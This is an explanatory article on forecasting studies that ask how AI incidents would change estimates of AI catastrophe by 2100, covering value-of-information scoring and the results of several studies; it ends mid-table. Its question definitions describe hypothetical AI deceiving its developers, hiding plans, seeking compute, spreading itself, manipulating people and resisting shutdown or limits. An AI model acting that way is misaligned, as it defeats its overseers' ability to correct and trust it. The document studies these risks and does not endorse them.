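# AI incidents as conditions in forecasting studies: how far warning shots move estimates of long-run catastrophe

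## How is an AI incident turned into a conditional forecast, and how is its value scored?

In writing on AI risk, a warning shot is an incident, short of a global catastrophe, in which an AI system causes harm or behaves dangerously. Such an incident could alert people to a greater danger. In several exercises since 2022, researchers have asked forecasters for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe by 2100, then described an incident and asked what the probability would be if the incident happened first. The difference between the two answers is the forecaster's estimate of how much the incident would change their forecast.

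Most of this work comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, whose researchers include Ezra Karger of the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago and Philip Tetlock of the Wharton School. The institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in 2022, a study of "conditional trees" from May 2022 to October 2023, and, in April and May 2023, an "adversarial collaboration" between skeptics and people concerned about AI. Many of the participants were superforecasters, generalists with a record of accurate short-range forecasts. Metaculus, a public forecasting site, hosts linked pairs of questions with a similar aim.

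Nobody can check a forecast about 2100 in time to learn from it, and there is little evidence that people forecast well that far ahead. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the report on the adversarial collaboration, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues concede that most research on judgmental forecasting covers geopolitical questions up to two years out. In one large comparison of superforecasters with other participants, the average question stayed open for 214 days. Tetlock and others have found that experts can beat a simple extrapolation of base rates over 25 years, at least on some kinds of question, but with far less accuracy than over two years. Nobody knows how much skill remains in forecasts about 2100.

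One remedy is to look for a nearer event that bears on the distant one. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from climate change. Whether more than two billion people will die or have to move because of it by 2100 is too remote to settle, but knowing the average global temperature in 2040 would narrow the range of answers, and a forecaster can state today by how much. This also commits the forecaster to a response in advance, so when the nearer event happens or its deadline passes, researchers can check whether the estimate moved as the forecaster said it would.

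### Writing the question

An incident must first become a yes-or-no question that somebody can later answer. In the conditional-tree study, interviewers asked 24 people, 21 of them experts on AI or existential risk, to name events that would greatly shift their estimate and had at least a 10% chance of happening. The answers were loose, and one interviewee proposed a future in which the biggest AI accident kills more than 100 people or does over $1 billion in economic damage.

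A team of question writers then drafted several versions of each prompt, looked for cases in which a version would resolve yes or no for the wrong reason, considered how hard it would be to judge, and settled on wording. They defined the accident as an event before 2050 in which an AI system causes at least 100 deaths, or more than $1 billion of damage within a year, and which later analyses cannot blame entirely on human error or malice. Without that last condition, any accident in which a person misused a machine containing AI might count. The writers also shifted thresholds when a prompt looked almost certain to resolve one way, because forecasts on such a question would be uninformative.

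The forecaster then supplies the conditional estimate. In the adversarial collaboration, the prompt began "Conditional on this question resolving positively (by 2030)" and then asked for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100. Most participants seem to have considered everything they could infer from being in such a world, not only the harm the event itself would do. Participants spent about ten minutes on a flash forecast and about an hour on an in-depth one, with written reasons. In the conditional-tree study, some answers were snap judgments made in a minute or less.

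### Three answers fix the fourth

U is the long-run outcome (the "ultimate question"), and C is the incident or other condition, which the researchers also call a crux. P(U) is the forecaster's current estimate of the chance of catastrophe, and P(C) is the chance that the condition comes true by its deadline. P(U|C), or "the probability of U given C", is the forecaster's estimate of U if the condition comes true, and P(U|not C) is the estimate if it does not.

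A forecaster cannot choose these four numbers freely. Today's estimate has to equal the average of the two conditional ones, with the likelihood of each as its weight:

P(U) = P(C) × P(U|C) + P(not C) × P(U|not C)

Anyone who states three of the numbers has therefore committed to the fourth.

Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of an imaginary forecaster, Alice. She sees a 20 percent chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and a 35 percent chance that AI will act to replicate itself and avoid shutdown by 2030. If it does, she puts the chance of catastrophe at 28 percent. Out of 1,000 possible futures, she expects AI to show this behavior in 350, and 98 of those (28 percent) to end in catastrophe. She expects 200 catastrophes in all, so the other 102 must fall among the 650 futures without the behavior. Her three estimates therefore imply a 15.7 percent chance of catastrophe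 without the behavior, or P(U|not C).

The researchers asked participants for P(U), P(C) and P(U|C), then used this identity to compute P(U|not C), which saved participants some work and helped catch errors. Sometimes the result was negative. In their example, an office worker has a 1 percent chance of leaving on time, a 10 percent chance of getting out of her afternoon meeting by 5:30, and a 50 percent chance of leaving on time if she gets out by then. The last two figures imply at least a 5 percent chance of leaving on time, so at least one of the three must be wrong. The researchers asked participants to revise forecasts with this kind of error. Of 647 sets of forecasts, they excluded six that remained incoherent and seven more in which P(U|not C) was exactly 0 or 100 percent, which they took to be mistakes.

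The shortcut is unreliable when the condition is likely. Suppose a forecaster puts U at 20 percent and an incident at 80 percent. If she answers 24 percent for P(U|C), she implies 4 percent for P(U|not C). If she answers 25 percent, she implies zero. Few people can keep an estimate about the year 2100 steady to within one percentage point.

In *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world*, Rajashree Agrawal and a co-author who works at Metaculus instead ask for all four numbers and treat a mismatch among them as a discovery. In their illustration, a person starts with P(U) at about 10 percent, thinks about a related event, does the algebra and arrives at 13 percent, because the original answer had left the event out. The 13 percent could come from thinking the event 30 percent likely, with U at 20 percent if it happens and 10 percent if it does not. The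 Forecasting Research Institute's *voivod*, a software package for scoring questions, has separate functions for people who gave three numbers and people who gave four. The superforecasters in the conditional-tree study followed the four-number practice, stating how they would update if each question came out yes and if it came out no.

### Value of information

An event can matter greatly to the long-run estimate and still be a poor thing to forecast, if it will almost certainly never happen. Value of information, or VOI, weighs the size of the change by its likelihood:

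VOI = P(C) × D(P(U|C) ‖ P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U|not C) ‖ P(U))

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard statistical measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. For a yes-or-no outcome, with p as the new estimate and q as the old one, it is

D(p ‖ q) = p × log(p/q) + (1 − p) × log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

One common way to grade a forecast is the log score, the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. A perfect forecast scores zero and all others score lower. If the new estimate p is right, D is how much higher a person who moved to p would score, on average, than a person who stayed at q. If the estimate does not change, D is zero. VOI averages D over the two ways C can turn out, so it is the improvement in log score that a forecaster expects from learning the answer to C.

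For Alice, in base-10 logarithms, the move from 20 to 28 percent has a divergence of 0.0080, and the move from 20 down to 15.7 percent has a divergence of 0.0027. Weighted by 0.35 and 0.65, they sum to 0.0045, the figure Rosenberg and colleagues give. The number depends on the base of the logarithm (it is 0.015 in bits), and sources do not always state the base correctly. The sample code that Agrawal and the co-author published uses base-10 logarithms, but its comments give the unit as bits.

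A VOI of 0.0045 tells most readers nothing, so the researchers compare it with the largest value any question could have for the same person. No question could be more informative than U itself, with an oracle to announce whether the catastrophe will come. The VOI of the oracle's answer equals the entropy of U, the standard measure of uncertainty:

H(U) = −P(U) × log P(U) − P(not U) × log P(not U)

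At 20 percent, the maximum VOI is 0.2173. Alice's unrounded VOI is 0.00453, or 2.08 percent of that, a ratio called the percent of maximum (POM). Learning whether a fairly alarming discovery, with a one-in-three chance of turning up within the decade, had occurred would on average settle about a fiftieth of Alice's uncertainty about catastrophe this century. This is a good question by the standards of the field, since Rosenberg and colleagues chose the numbers to match questions that their concerned participants ranked near the top.

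VOI is also the average fall in the entropy of U, so POM can be read as a share of uncertainty removed. McCaslin and colleagues note this but mistakenly equate the divergence with the fall in entropy after a yes answer alone. The two are equal only on average over both answers. If AI does show the behavior, Alice's estimate moves from 20 percent toward 50 percent, and her entropy rises from 0.217 to 0.258. Her entropy falls if the behavior does not appear, and the average over both answers is a reduction of 0.0045. For people who start with a low estimate, most warning shots that move them at all will leave them less sure than before about how the century will turn out.

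Dividing by the maximum matters most for skeptics. A forecaster at 0.1 percent regards the matter as nearly settled, so even the oracle is worth only 0.0034 to that person, against 0.24 to a forecaster at 25 percent. Raw VOI therefore makes every question look trivial to a skeptic. Rosenberg and colleagues say that they chose logarithms because a change from 0.1 to 0.2 percent is often more significant than a change from 15 to 18 percent, but the logarithm alone does not rank them that way. The divergence for the second change is still about nine times that for the first (with squared differences, as in the Brier score, it would be 900 times). POM does rank the first change higher, at nearly 5 percent of that forecaster's maximum, against about 0.8 percent for the second.

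As a yardstick for later figures, Rosenberg and colleagues found each participant's most informative question and took the median of those scores. It was 5.29 percent of the maximum in the concerned group and 9.53 percent among the skeptics. They describe the skeptics' figure as equivalent to a forecaster at 1 percent who thinks a condition is 20 percent likely and would move to 3.37 percent if it came true and 0.41 percent if it did not. Both medians are probably slightly too high, because each person's best score out of 37 is bound to include some luck. A companion measure, value of discrimination, is how much an answer would narrow or widen the disagreement between two people.

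### The ceiling on an update

Go back to the identity for P(U). Neither of its two terms can be negative, so the first cannot be larger than the whole, and P(C) × P(U|C) cannot exceed P(U). Dividing by P(C) gives a ceiling:

P(U|C) ≤ P(U) / P(C)

Relative risk is P(U|C) divided by P(U), or how many times higher the estimate becomes if the incident happens. It can therefore never exceed one divided by P(C). An incident that a forecaster thinks is 50 percent likely can at most double the estimate. This limit is a rule of probability and does not depend on any facts about AI. A forecaster who expects an incident has already included most of its implications in the current estimate.

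| Chance the forecaster gives the incident | Highest coherent estimate after it, starting from 0.1% | Highest coherent estimate after it, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.125% | 25% |
| 50% | 0.2% | 40% |
| 20% | 0.5% | 100% |
| 10% | 1% | no limit |
| 1% | 10% | no limit |
| 0.1% | 100% | no limit |

The ceiling tightly constrains skeptics but hardly affects concerned forecasters. Alice, at 20 percent, could have answered as high as 57 percent for her 35-percent event. A skeptic at 0.1 percent who thought the same event equally likely could not coherently have gone above 0.29 percent. Rosenberg and colleagues apply the same limit in reverse, noting that a forecaster at 0.1 percent can expect at most a 10 percent chance of ever rising above 1 percent. McCaslin and colleagues give the more extreme example of a forecaster at one in a million, who must believe there is at most a one-in-a-thousand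 chance of ever learning something that would raise the estimate to 0.1 percent.

One skeptic in the adversarial collaboration arrived at this rule without a formula. The participant started with a forecast of 0.000001 percent and estimated about a 50 percent chance that events over the next seven years would change it, almost certainly upward. The participant then thought, "maybe that means my forecast is too low", and raised it tenfold. A later revision took the figure to 0.0001 percent, "with frankly very little in the way of logic". The reasoning behind the tenfold increase was sound, because a forecaster who expects to move up and never down should raise the forecast now.

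The ceiling also applies to the conditional-tree study, whose interviewers asked for events with at least a 10 percent chance. Such an event can raise the estimate of the person who named it no more than tenfold. The cap is looser for some interviewees, who judged the 10 percent on the assumption that an earlier event in their tree had already happened. Even so, the rule steered the interviews away from rare, shocking incidents that might multiply an estimate by fifty and toward more plausible events that could raise it less.

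By similar arithmetic, a decade without the event could lower Alice's estimate much only if she had thought the event fairly likely. If she had given it a 1 percent chance instead of 35, her estimate after the deadline passed without it would have to lie between 19.2 and 20.2 percent, whatever estimate she would have given had it happened.

### Red flags and cruxes

Rosenberg and colleagues distinguish cruxes from red flags, though discussions of AI risk often use "crux" for both. A crux is a question with high value of information (VOI), meaning a forecaster expects to learn from its answer. A red flag is an event that would greatly raise the forecaster's estimate of catastrophe if it happened, however unlikely it is.

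An event can be an extreme red flag and have almost no VOI. Suppose a forecaster would raise an estimate from 25 to 75 percent after some incident, but gives the incident one chance in a thousand. The POM of that question is 0.1 percent, about a twentieth of the score of Alice's question, even though this forecaster's estimate would rise by fifty points and Alice's by only eight. The score is low because the incident does not happen in 999 cases out of a thousand, and the forecaster learns almost nothing from its absence.

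In the adversarial collaboration, an in-depth question on "escalating warning shots" describes two AI-caused disasters by 2030, the second larger than the first. Skeptics' median probability for this was 0.25 percent, and their median estimate of existential catastrophe would have risen from about 0.1 to 1.3 percent if it happened, a relative risk of about thirteen. The median POM among skeptics was 0.01 percent, but putting the three medians into the formula gives about 0.7 percent. The results differ because the researchers scored each person first and then took the median score, and the person with the median P(C) need not be the person with the median P(U|C). McCaslin and colleagues give the same warning about their averages. A group's published VOI therefore cannot be rebuilt from its published probabilities, and both can be right even where they seem to disagree about how much an incident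 matters.

VOI is the right measure for choosing which questions to track, because attention is limited and most red flags never occur. The distance between P(U) and P(U|C) is the right measure of how people would respond to a disaster, because P(C) no longer matters once the incident has happened. Warning shots tend to be dramatic and, at least to skeptics, improbable, so they tend to score low on VOI, but the same skeptics might still change their estimates substantially if one occurred.

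### What counts as the catastrophe

The definition of U varies across the studies, although the account above treats it as a single outcome. The tournament defined extinction as the global population falling below 5,000, and counted it as due to AI if the deaths would not have occurred, or would have been extremely unlikely, without AI's substantial involvement within the preceding year. The conditional-tree study kept that threshold and counted extinction at any time before 2100 with AI as a proximate cause. Its authors posted several of their highest-scoring questions to two public forecasting platforms, and the Metaculus series that grew out of the study also has extinction as its outcome.

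The adversarial collaboration used a wider definition of existential catastrophe, which included both human extinction and an "unrecoverable collapse". In such a collapse, starting before 2100 and lasting at least a million years, either global GDP stays under $1 trillion a year in 2022 dollars or the population stays under one million. The test of cause also differed, requiring more than 80 percent of a panel of researchers employed by the project's funder, Open Philanthropy, to believe that the catastrophe would not have happened without developments in AI after 2022. Humanity choosing to become digital would not count.

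Details like these in a question's wording change estimates even when nothing about AI has changed. One skeptic raised an estimate from 0.1 percent to 0.3 percent, partly after realizing that a disaster before 2100 would count if it led to certain extinction in 2120 or 2220. The same person then lowered it to 0.2 percent, partly after working out that a GDP below $1 trillion implied the death of at least 85 percent of the population.

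Larger changes to the definition of U matter more. In the tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 0.38 percent chance of extinction due to AI by 2100 and a 2.13 percent chance of a milder outcome that the organizers called a catastrophe. In the adversarial collaboration, the median skeptic ended at 0.12 percent for existential catastrophe but gave 1 percent to AI killing more than 60 percent of humanity within five years. The same change raised the concerned group's median from 20 to 32 percent. Changing U thus multiplied the skeptics' median by about eight and the concerned group's by 1.6.

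Percentages from different studies are therefore not directly comparable. Relative risks are somewhat more comparable, because part of the difference in definition cancels when P(U|C) and P(U) share the same U. But an incident in which AI kills many people could raise the chance of a collapse by a much larger factor than the chance that fewer than 5,000 people survive, and the same forecaster would then report a different ratio for each definition.

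## What did the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ask about AI incidents?

The organizers of the 2022 tournament did not ask how an AI incident would change estimates of catastrophe. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, states that the tournament had no conditional questions about AI extinction. The organizers put a few such questions to participants in a survey afterwards, but they asked about the arrival of advanced AI, not accidents or dangerous behavior. The tournament matters to the study of warning shots because it exposed a large disagreement between experts and superforecasters. Later studies looked for the source of that disagreement by using conditional questions, including some about incidents.

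### Participants and incentives

The tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 forecasters, 80 of them superforecasters and 89 experts. According to Rosenberg and colleagues, the experts included well-published AI researchers, graduate students with a background in synthetic biology, and generalists who study existential risk at think tanks. Only about 30 AI experts answered the questions on AI risk, so the expert medians below come from a small group.

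Over four stages, participants worked in teams, revised their own forecasts and wrote down their reasons. Persuasion was part of the design from the start. The recruitment call, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, told applicants that teams would write explanations meant to change other people's views, and the organizers gave prizes for good explanations.

A normal forecasting tournament rewards accuracy once the answers are known, which is hard to do for questions about the distant future. Three months before the tournament began, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that this made such tournaments a poor fit for the subject. For forecasts about years after 2030, the organizers therefore used reciprocal scoring. Each participant gave a forecast and also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters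 would say, and whoever predicted the others best got the highest score.

Some evidence links reciprocal scores to accuracy on short-range questions, but nobody knows whether the link holds over decades. In the tournament, people with high reciprocal scores tended to give low estimates of risk. The fifth of superforecasters with the highest scores gave a median 0.088 percent chance of extinction due to AI by 2100, about a quarter of the figure for all superforecasters. The better judges may have been less worried, but the score may also partly measure how well superforecasters know their colleagues. They are a fairly small community who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another, and they outscored the experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. The two groups predicted the experts' views about equally well.

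### What the organizers asked about AI

Participants answered two questions about long-run harm, each for three dates. One was about catastrophe, defined as AI causing the death of more than 10 percent of humanity within five years. The other was about extinction and used the 5,000-person threshold already described.

| Median forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
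| AI catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI extinction, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Karger at one point recalls different figures for the tournament's estimates of AI extinction, 6 percent for experts and 1 percent for superforecasters. Earlier in the conversation, he had given those figures for extinction from any cause.

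The superforecasters gave nuclear weapons a 4 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2100, nearly twice the chance they gave AI. But they thought AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction.

Some other AI questions would be settled sooner, but none of these described an AI system causing harm. Participants forecast how well language models would score on several standard tests and in what year an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. They also forecast whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, known for his work on superintelligence, would affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists.

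Dividing the median estimate for AI extinction by the median estimate for AI catastrophe gives the closest thing to a forecast conditional on an AI disaster. The result suggests that superforecasters gave an AI catastrophe this century about an 18 percent chance of ending in extinction, and AI experts 25 percent. These ratios are not anyone's actual answers, and they assume that an extinction would also count as a catastrophe, which might not hold if the deaths were spread over many years. With those cautions, the two groups were not far apart on how likely a huge AI disaster would be to cause extinction. They differed mostly on whether such a disaster would happen, which the experts rated almost six times as likely. But an event that kills some 800 million people is far too large to be a warning shot, and the table doesn't show how either group would have reacted to one that killed a hundred.

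Incidents did come up in the teams' written arguments, as possible routes to catastrophe. One team imagined a military cyberweapon that learns to improve itself, passes a test in which it starts a simulated nuclear war, and then decides to prove itself by starting a real one. Arguments against extinction were often about the logistics of killing everyone. Another team pointed out that about two million people live in the Sahara, and that uncontacted tribes alone may number ten thousand, twice the tournament's extinction threshold of 5,000 survivors.

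### Conditions after the event

After the tournament, the organizers asked participants to assume that advanced AI had arrived by 2070, and defined it in two ways. AGI meant that cheap AI systems could fully substitute for human labor, or had transformed the world to a comparable degree. Transformative AI meant that world GDP in some year exceeded the highest earlier annual figure by more than 15 percent. Only some participants replied, so Hadshar compares their answers with the same people's tournament forecasts.

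| Median chance of extinction by 2100 | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| No condition | 0.225% | 2% |
| AGI by 2070 | 1% | 6% |
| Transformative AI by 2070 | 1% | 3% |

The superforecasters' estimate became 4.4 times as high under either condition. The experts' tripled with AGI and rose by half with transformative AI.

These multiples may be too large because the question wording changed between the rows. The tournament asked about extinction caused by AI. The survey, as Hadshar quotes it, asked for "the probability of human extinction" given AGI by 2070, without naming a cause. If respondents included every cause, the right baseline is the estimate for extinction from all causes, which was 1 percent for superforecasters and 6 percent for experts in general. Both groups gave the same figures on the assumption of AGI, so on this reading AGI would add no risk. However, the experts'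 estimate given transformative AI was 3 percent, which suggests that many did have AI in mind, since otherwise their answers would imply that explosive economic growth halves the risk. We can't tell from the survey whether respondents included every cause, so the fourfold increase is probably best treated as an upper figure.

Taken at face value, the answers still limit how much the arrival of AI could explain. *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs* gives median probabilities of transformative AI by 2070 of 3.75 percent for superforecasters and 16 percent for experts. Putting the superforecasters' three medians into the identity for P(U) gives an extinction risk of about 0.19 percent in the futures where transformative AI does not arrive by then. Those futures account for five sixths of the superforecasters' total estimate and about three quarters of the experts'. Part of this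 risk must come from AI that arrives between 2070 and 2100, and part may come from AI that kills without first making people richer. The fractions are rough because they combine group medians.

### Did short-run forecasts explain the gap?

The experts might have been more worried simply because they expected AI to progress faster. In that case the two groups should also have disagreed about the next few years, and events would soon show who was right.

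Rosenberg and colleagues report that the groups often agreed about short-term developments while disagreeing about extinction. For example, the experts expected the mathematics gold medal in 2030 and the superforecasters expected it in 2035. That five-year gap looks small beside the eightfold difference in their estimates of the chance of extinction. But the groups did disagree about whether Bostrom would affirm the existence of AGI by 2030, which the experts gave a 9 percent chance and the superforecasters 1 percent.

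The survey offers another check, because assuming AGI by 2070 removes most of the disagreement over timing. The experts' median was about nine times the superforecasters' without that assumption and still six times with it. Assuming transformative AI reduced the ratio to three, but the gap in percentage points did not shrink under either condition. Different expectations about when AI will arrive therefore seem to explain some of the disagreement, but much of it remains when people accept the same premise.

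Debate did not remove the disagreement either. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, conclude that neither side materially moved the other in four months of discussion, even though both had incentives to share their best arguments. According to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, the spread of the superforecasters' estimates for the date of advanced AI narrowed by 38 percent during the tournament, while the experts' spread widened by 35 percent. On the Bostrom question, the experts' spread tripled. The tournament's report, *Forecasting existential risks* (Karger, 2023), describes the failure to converge as the project's most puzzling scientific question.

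### The forecasts that came due

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers, and the institute scored the forecasts on them in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Both groups had underestimated AI progress. The institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

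| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

On average, the experts had given these outcomes a 24.6 percent chance and the superforecasters 9.7 percent. The gold-level result came five years earlier than the experts had predicted and ten years earlier than the superforecasters had. The experts were less wrong every time, but all four results came from the same surge in language models, so they are closer to one surprise than four independent ones.

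Across all 38 questions, however, the experts and superforecasters were nearly equally accurate, partly because some experts expected fast change in AI but others expected it in climate technology, where it did not happen. Green hydrogen cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $3.50 among experts and $4.50 among superforecasters. Individuals in both groups were also no more accurate than two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend.

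The institute then checked whether short-run accuracy correlated with participants' estimates of the long-run risks. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. This weakens the case for trusting the low estimates of people with high reciprocal scores, since more accurate participants did not tend to give lower estimates. It gives little support to high estimates either. The 38 questions included bioweapons, carbon capture and nuclear weapons as well as AI, and skill at forecasting the price of hydrogen may have little to do with skill at forecasting whether AI will kill everyone.

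Faster AI progress than they expected should arguably have raised the superforecasters' estimates somewhat, because it makes an early arrival of advanced AI more likely. The survey suggests that a median superforecaster who became certain of transformative AI by 2070 would go from 0.225 percent to about 1 percent, still well below where the experts had started. To go higher, that person would have to decide that such AI is more dangerous than they had thought, and none of the questions that came due by 2025 tested this.

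### Had the participants heard the arguments?

Many readers of the tournament's results doubted that the two sides had really engaged with each other. The blogger Scott Alexander, whom Rosenberg and colleagues quote, thought that many participants had never seen the arguments that AI could cause human extinction before, and that a couple of months, shared with a dozen other questions, was too little time to absorb them. Damien Laird reported in a post-mortem of the tournament that his team's comments and messages had dwindled as it went on. Peter McCluskey, who took part, noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. He also admitted that he was unprepared to argue with smart people who thought recent AI advances were hype. He had spent so much time on LessWrong, a forum where concern about AI is common, that he had mostly forgotten such people could exist.

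If the critics were right that the gap was a by-product of a crowded tournament, a longer and better-informed debate should have closed much of it. Rosenberg and colleagues designed the 2023 adversarial collaboration partly to test this.

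## What did the conditional-tree study find about warning shots?

Of the possible events by 2030 in the conditional-tree study, skeptical superforecasters and concerned experts both gave the highest score to AI systems shutting large numbers of people out of their bank accounts, elections, jobs or homes. If that happened, the superforecasters' estimates of extinction by 2100 would be 13.4 times as high on average. But that average comes almost entirely from one of the eight superforecasters, and the other seven would hardly change their estimates.

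### From interviews to a survey

McCaslin and colleagues held 24 interviews of about an hour each. They wanted people with a range of views on how soon advanced AI will arrive and how dangerous it will be, but they found their 21 experts through their funder and their own contacts, and most were worried. Thirteen put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 above 10 percent, and only one put it below 1 percent. The researchers added three superforecasters with estimates under 10 percent to represent less worried views.

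Each interviewee gave a starting estimate, then spent five or ten minutes listing events that could happen by an early date, often 2030, and would raise that estimate a lot. They picked the best event, or a combination of events, and gave a new estimate assuming it had happened. The interviewer drew the result as a diagram and moved on to a later date, so a full interview traced one path of worsening signs toward 2100. People who started with a very high estimate sometimes described events that would lower it instead. The researchers promised $1,000 to anyone whose interview produced one of the most valuable questions.

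On average, the new estimate was 1.9 times the starting one, and the middle half of the multiples lay between 1.3 and 2. That is small for events that people picked because they would be alarming, but people with high starting estimates can't raise them by a large multiple. An estimate of 60 percent, for example, can't double. The interviewers also noticed that people tended to propose dramatic, unlikely events over duller, likelier ones. Apart from setting the 10 percent minimum, they did not ask how likely each event was, and they later wished they had.

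Fifteen of the 21 experts named signs related to alignment, meaning whether AI systems reliably pursue what their makers intend, and ten named concrete harms.

The interviews led to 75 questions, too many to rate carefully, so the researchers screened them quickly first. Eight superforecasters, all with estimates of about 1 percent or lower, spent roughly a minute on each question. Five colleagues who had spent a lot of time with concerned experts stood in for the experts at this stage. They ranked their ten favorite questions for each period and gave quick estimates for those.

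The researchers then chose 13 questions for closer study. Most had scored well with the superforecasters or the stand-ins, or looked likely to explain the disagreement between the two groups. To check the screening, the researchers also drew two at random from the questions that both groups had ranked in the bottom half. The last two were popular AI questions from Metaculus.

In July 2023, the same eight superforecasters answered the 13 questions, spending about 20 minutes on each. They had also completed the adversarial collaboration by then. Eleven experts from that project's list of candidates each answered three or six questions chosen at random, so only four to six experts rated each question. As in the adversarial collaboration, participants gave P(C) and P(U|C) for each question. Before the conditional questions, the average estimate of extinction by 2100 was 0.25 percent among the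 superforecasters and 16.8 percent among the experts.

In a later survey, seven of the superforecasters rated eight more platform questions and two more from the interviews. Experts did not take part, so there are no expert ratings for the deadliest of the incidents described below.

### Four incidents and their thresholds

Each question's code combines letters identifying the interviewee with the year of the deadline. Four of the questions included in the longer surveys describe an AI system causing harm or behaving dangerously.

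CX30, "administrative disempowerment", can come true by 2030 in any of five ways. AI systems would have to do at least one of the following:

- keep at least 1 percent of a country's people from much of their money for a year, or freeze domestic assets worth at least 0.5 percent of its GDP for as long;
- stop at least 5 percent of voting-age citizens in a liberal democracy from voting in a national election, or throw out their votes;
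- restrict the movement of more than 3 percent of a country's residents for three months;
- restrict access to the internet, or to legal parts of it, for more than 10 percent of the population for three months;
- legally bar more than 5 percent of citizens from some type or area of housing or employment for a year.

For comparison, the question writers noted that felon voting laws exclude about 2.5 percent of voting-age Americans and that 81,000 people in the United States were on the No Fly List in 2016. Governments impose both exclusions on purpose, and the question's wording doesn't require the AI to act against its operators' wishes, so a government that used AI to run a very large blacklist would satisfy it. The interviewee had pictured something more specific, in which the lockout caused significant harm and the response was a "crappy workaround" or "security theater", but the final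 wording leaves out the response.

ZD30, the "deceptive AI warning shot", has a much lower bar. It comes true if any of three things happens by 2030. The first is that a system from one of the top three AI labs does something its designers did not intend, and an official or company inquiry finds that it acted, or may have acted, deceptively toward its developers, including by passive concealment. The second is that an unintended action by such a system does at least $10,000 of damage and a panel of experts concludes that the system was hiding its plans. The third is that a top lab publicly reports that one of its most advanced systems behaved deceptively, even if no damage resulted. The study's short summary of the question mentions "a costly incident", which is stricter than the full text.

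ZA50 is about power-seeking. It is met if, by 2050, developers try to disable or destroy one of their own AI systems that cost at least $5 million to develop, either voluntarily or because a regulator makes them. The system must first have done at least one thing on a list that includes acquiring a large amount of computing power, taking control of a bank account, trying to manipulate people into acting for it, getting into the controls of infrastructure or weapons, spreading itself, resisting its developers' attempts to limit it, and hacking.

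CX50 is by far the most severe. It requires that AI systems kill more than a million people by 2050, in one incident or a series of related incidents within a year. A panel of experts must find that no human in nominal control intended the deaths. Within two years of that, a panel must also find that the world's response has cut the chance of a similar disaster over the next three years by less than 10 percent.

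| Question | Superforecasters: P(C) | Relative risk | POM | Experts: P(C) | Relative risk | POM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CX30, administrative disempowerment by 2030 | 16% | 13.4 | 3.55% | 37% | 1.9 | 1.26% |
| ZD30, deceptive AI by 2030 | 32% | 3.2 | 0.98% | 66% | 1.1 | 0.85% |
| ZA50, power-seeking and shutdown by 2050 | 38% | 2.4 | 1.59% | 54% | 1.4 | 3.00% |
| CX50, over a million deaths and a weak response by 2050 | 6% | 23.2 | 6.34% | not asked | not asked | not asked |

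All figures are group averages, and POM is again the percent of maximum. For the two 2050 questions, the superforecasters' P(C) comes from the geometric mean of their odds, which differs somewhat from an ordinary average.

The experts gave each of the three incidents they rated a higher probability than the superforecasters did, and would have multiplied their estimates by less if it happened. This is partly because the more probable a forecaster thinks an incident is, the less it can raise their estimate. An expert who gives ZD30 a 66 percent chance cannot coherently multiply an estimate by more than about 1.5 if it happens.

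The experts' most informative question was not about an incident but about whether the world would still lack an aligned AGI by 2070 (CX70). Its POM was 14.7 percent, almost five times that of ZA50. A question about heavy AI spending combined with little progress on safety came second, at 10.2 percent. The experts' questions with deadlines after 2030 averaged 5.9 percent, compared with 0.63 percent for those due by 2030. This gap was statistically significant and held when the researchers removed any one question or respondent. These experts expected to learn most after 2030, and an incident in the next few years would have told them little.

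One of the 24 interviewees supplied the top-scoring question for each group in each period. These questions were all among CX30, CX50 and CX70, whose shared letters show that they came from the same interview.

### One forecaster's hundredfold update

The relative risk of 13.4 for CX30 is too high to have come only from forecasters who gave the event a 16 percent chance. Someone who gives an event that chance can multiply an estimate by at most 6.25 if it happens. Since 13.4 is an average, at least one forecaster must have thought the event much less likely than 16 percent and made a much larger update.

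McCaslin and colleagues describe that forecaster in a note. The forecaster gave CX30, in which AI locks people out of ordinary life, a 0.5 percent chance, and would have raised their estimate of extinction from 0.1 percent to 10 percent if it happened. Out of 10,000 possible futures, the forecaster therefore expected CX30 in 50 and extinction in ten. CX30 would happen in five of those ten, so it accounted for half of the forecaster's total risk. Learning whether CX30 had happened would have been worth 25 percent of the maximum.

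The researchers checked for a typing error, such as a misplaced decimal point, and concluded that the answer was genuine. The answer of 10 percent is at least coherent, since someone who gives catastrophe a 0.1 percent chance and the event a 0.5 percent chance can put the chance of catastrophe given the event at up to 20 percent.

The published averages show what is left without this person:

| CX30, superforecasters | All eight | The one forecaster | The other seven |
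|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of the event | 16% | 0.5% | 18% |
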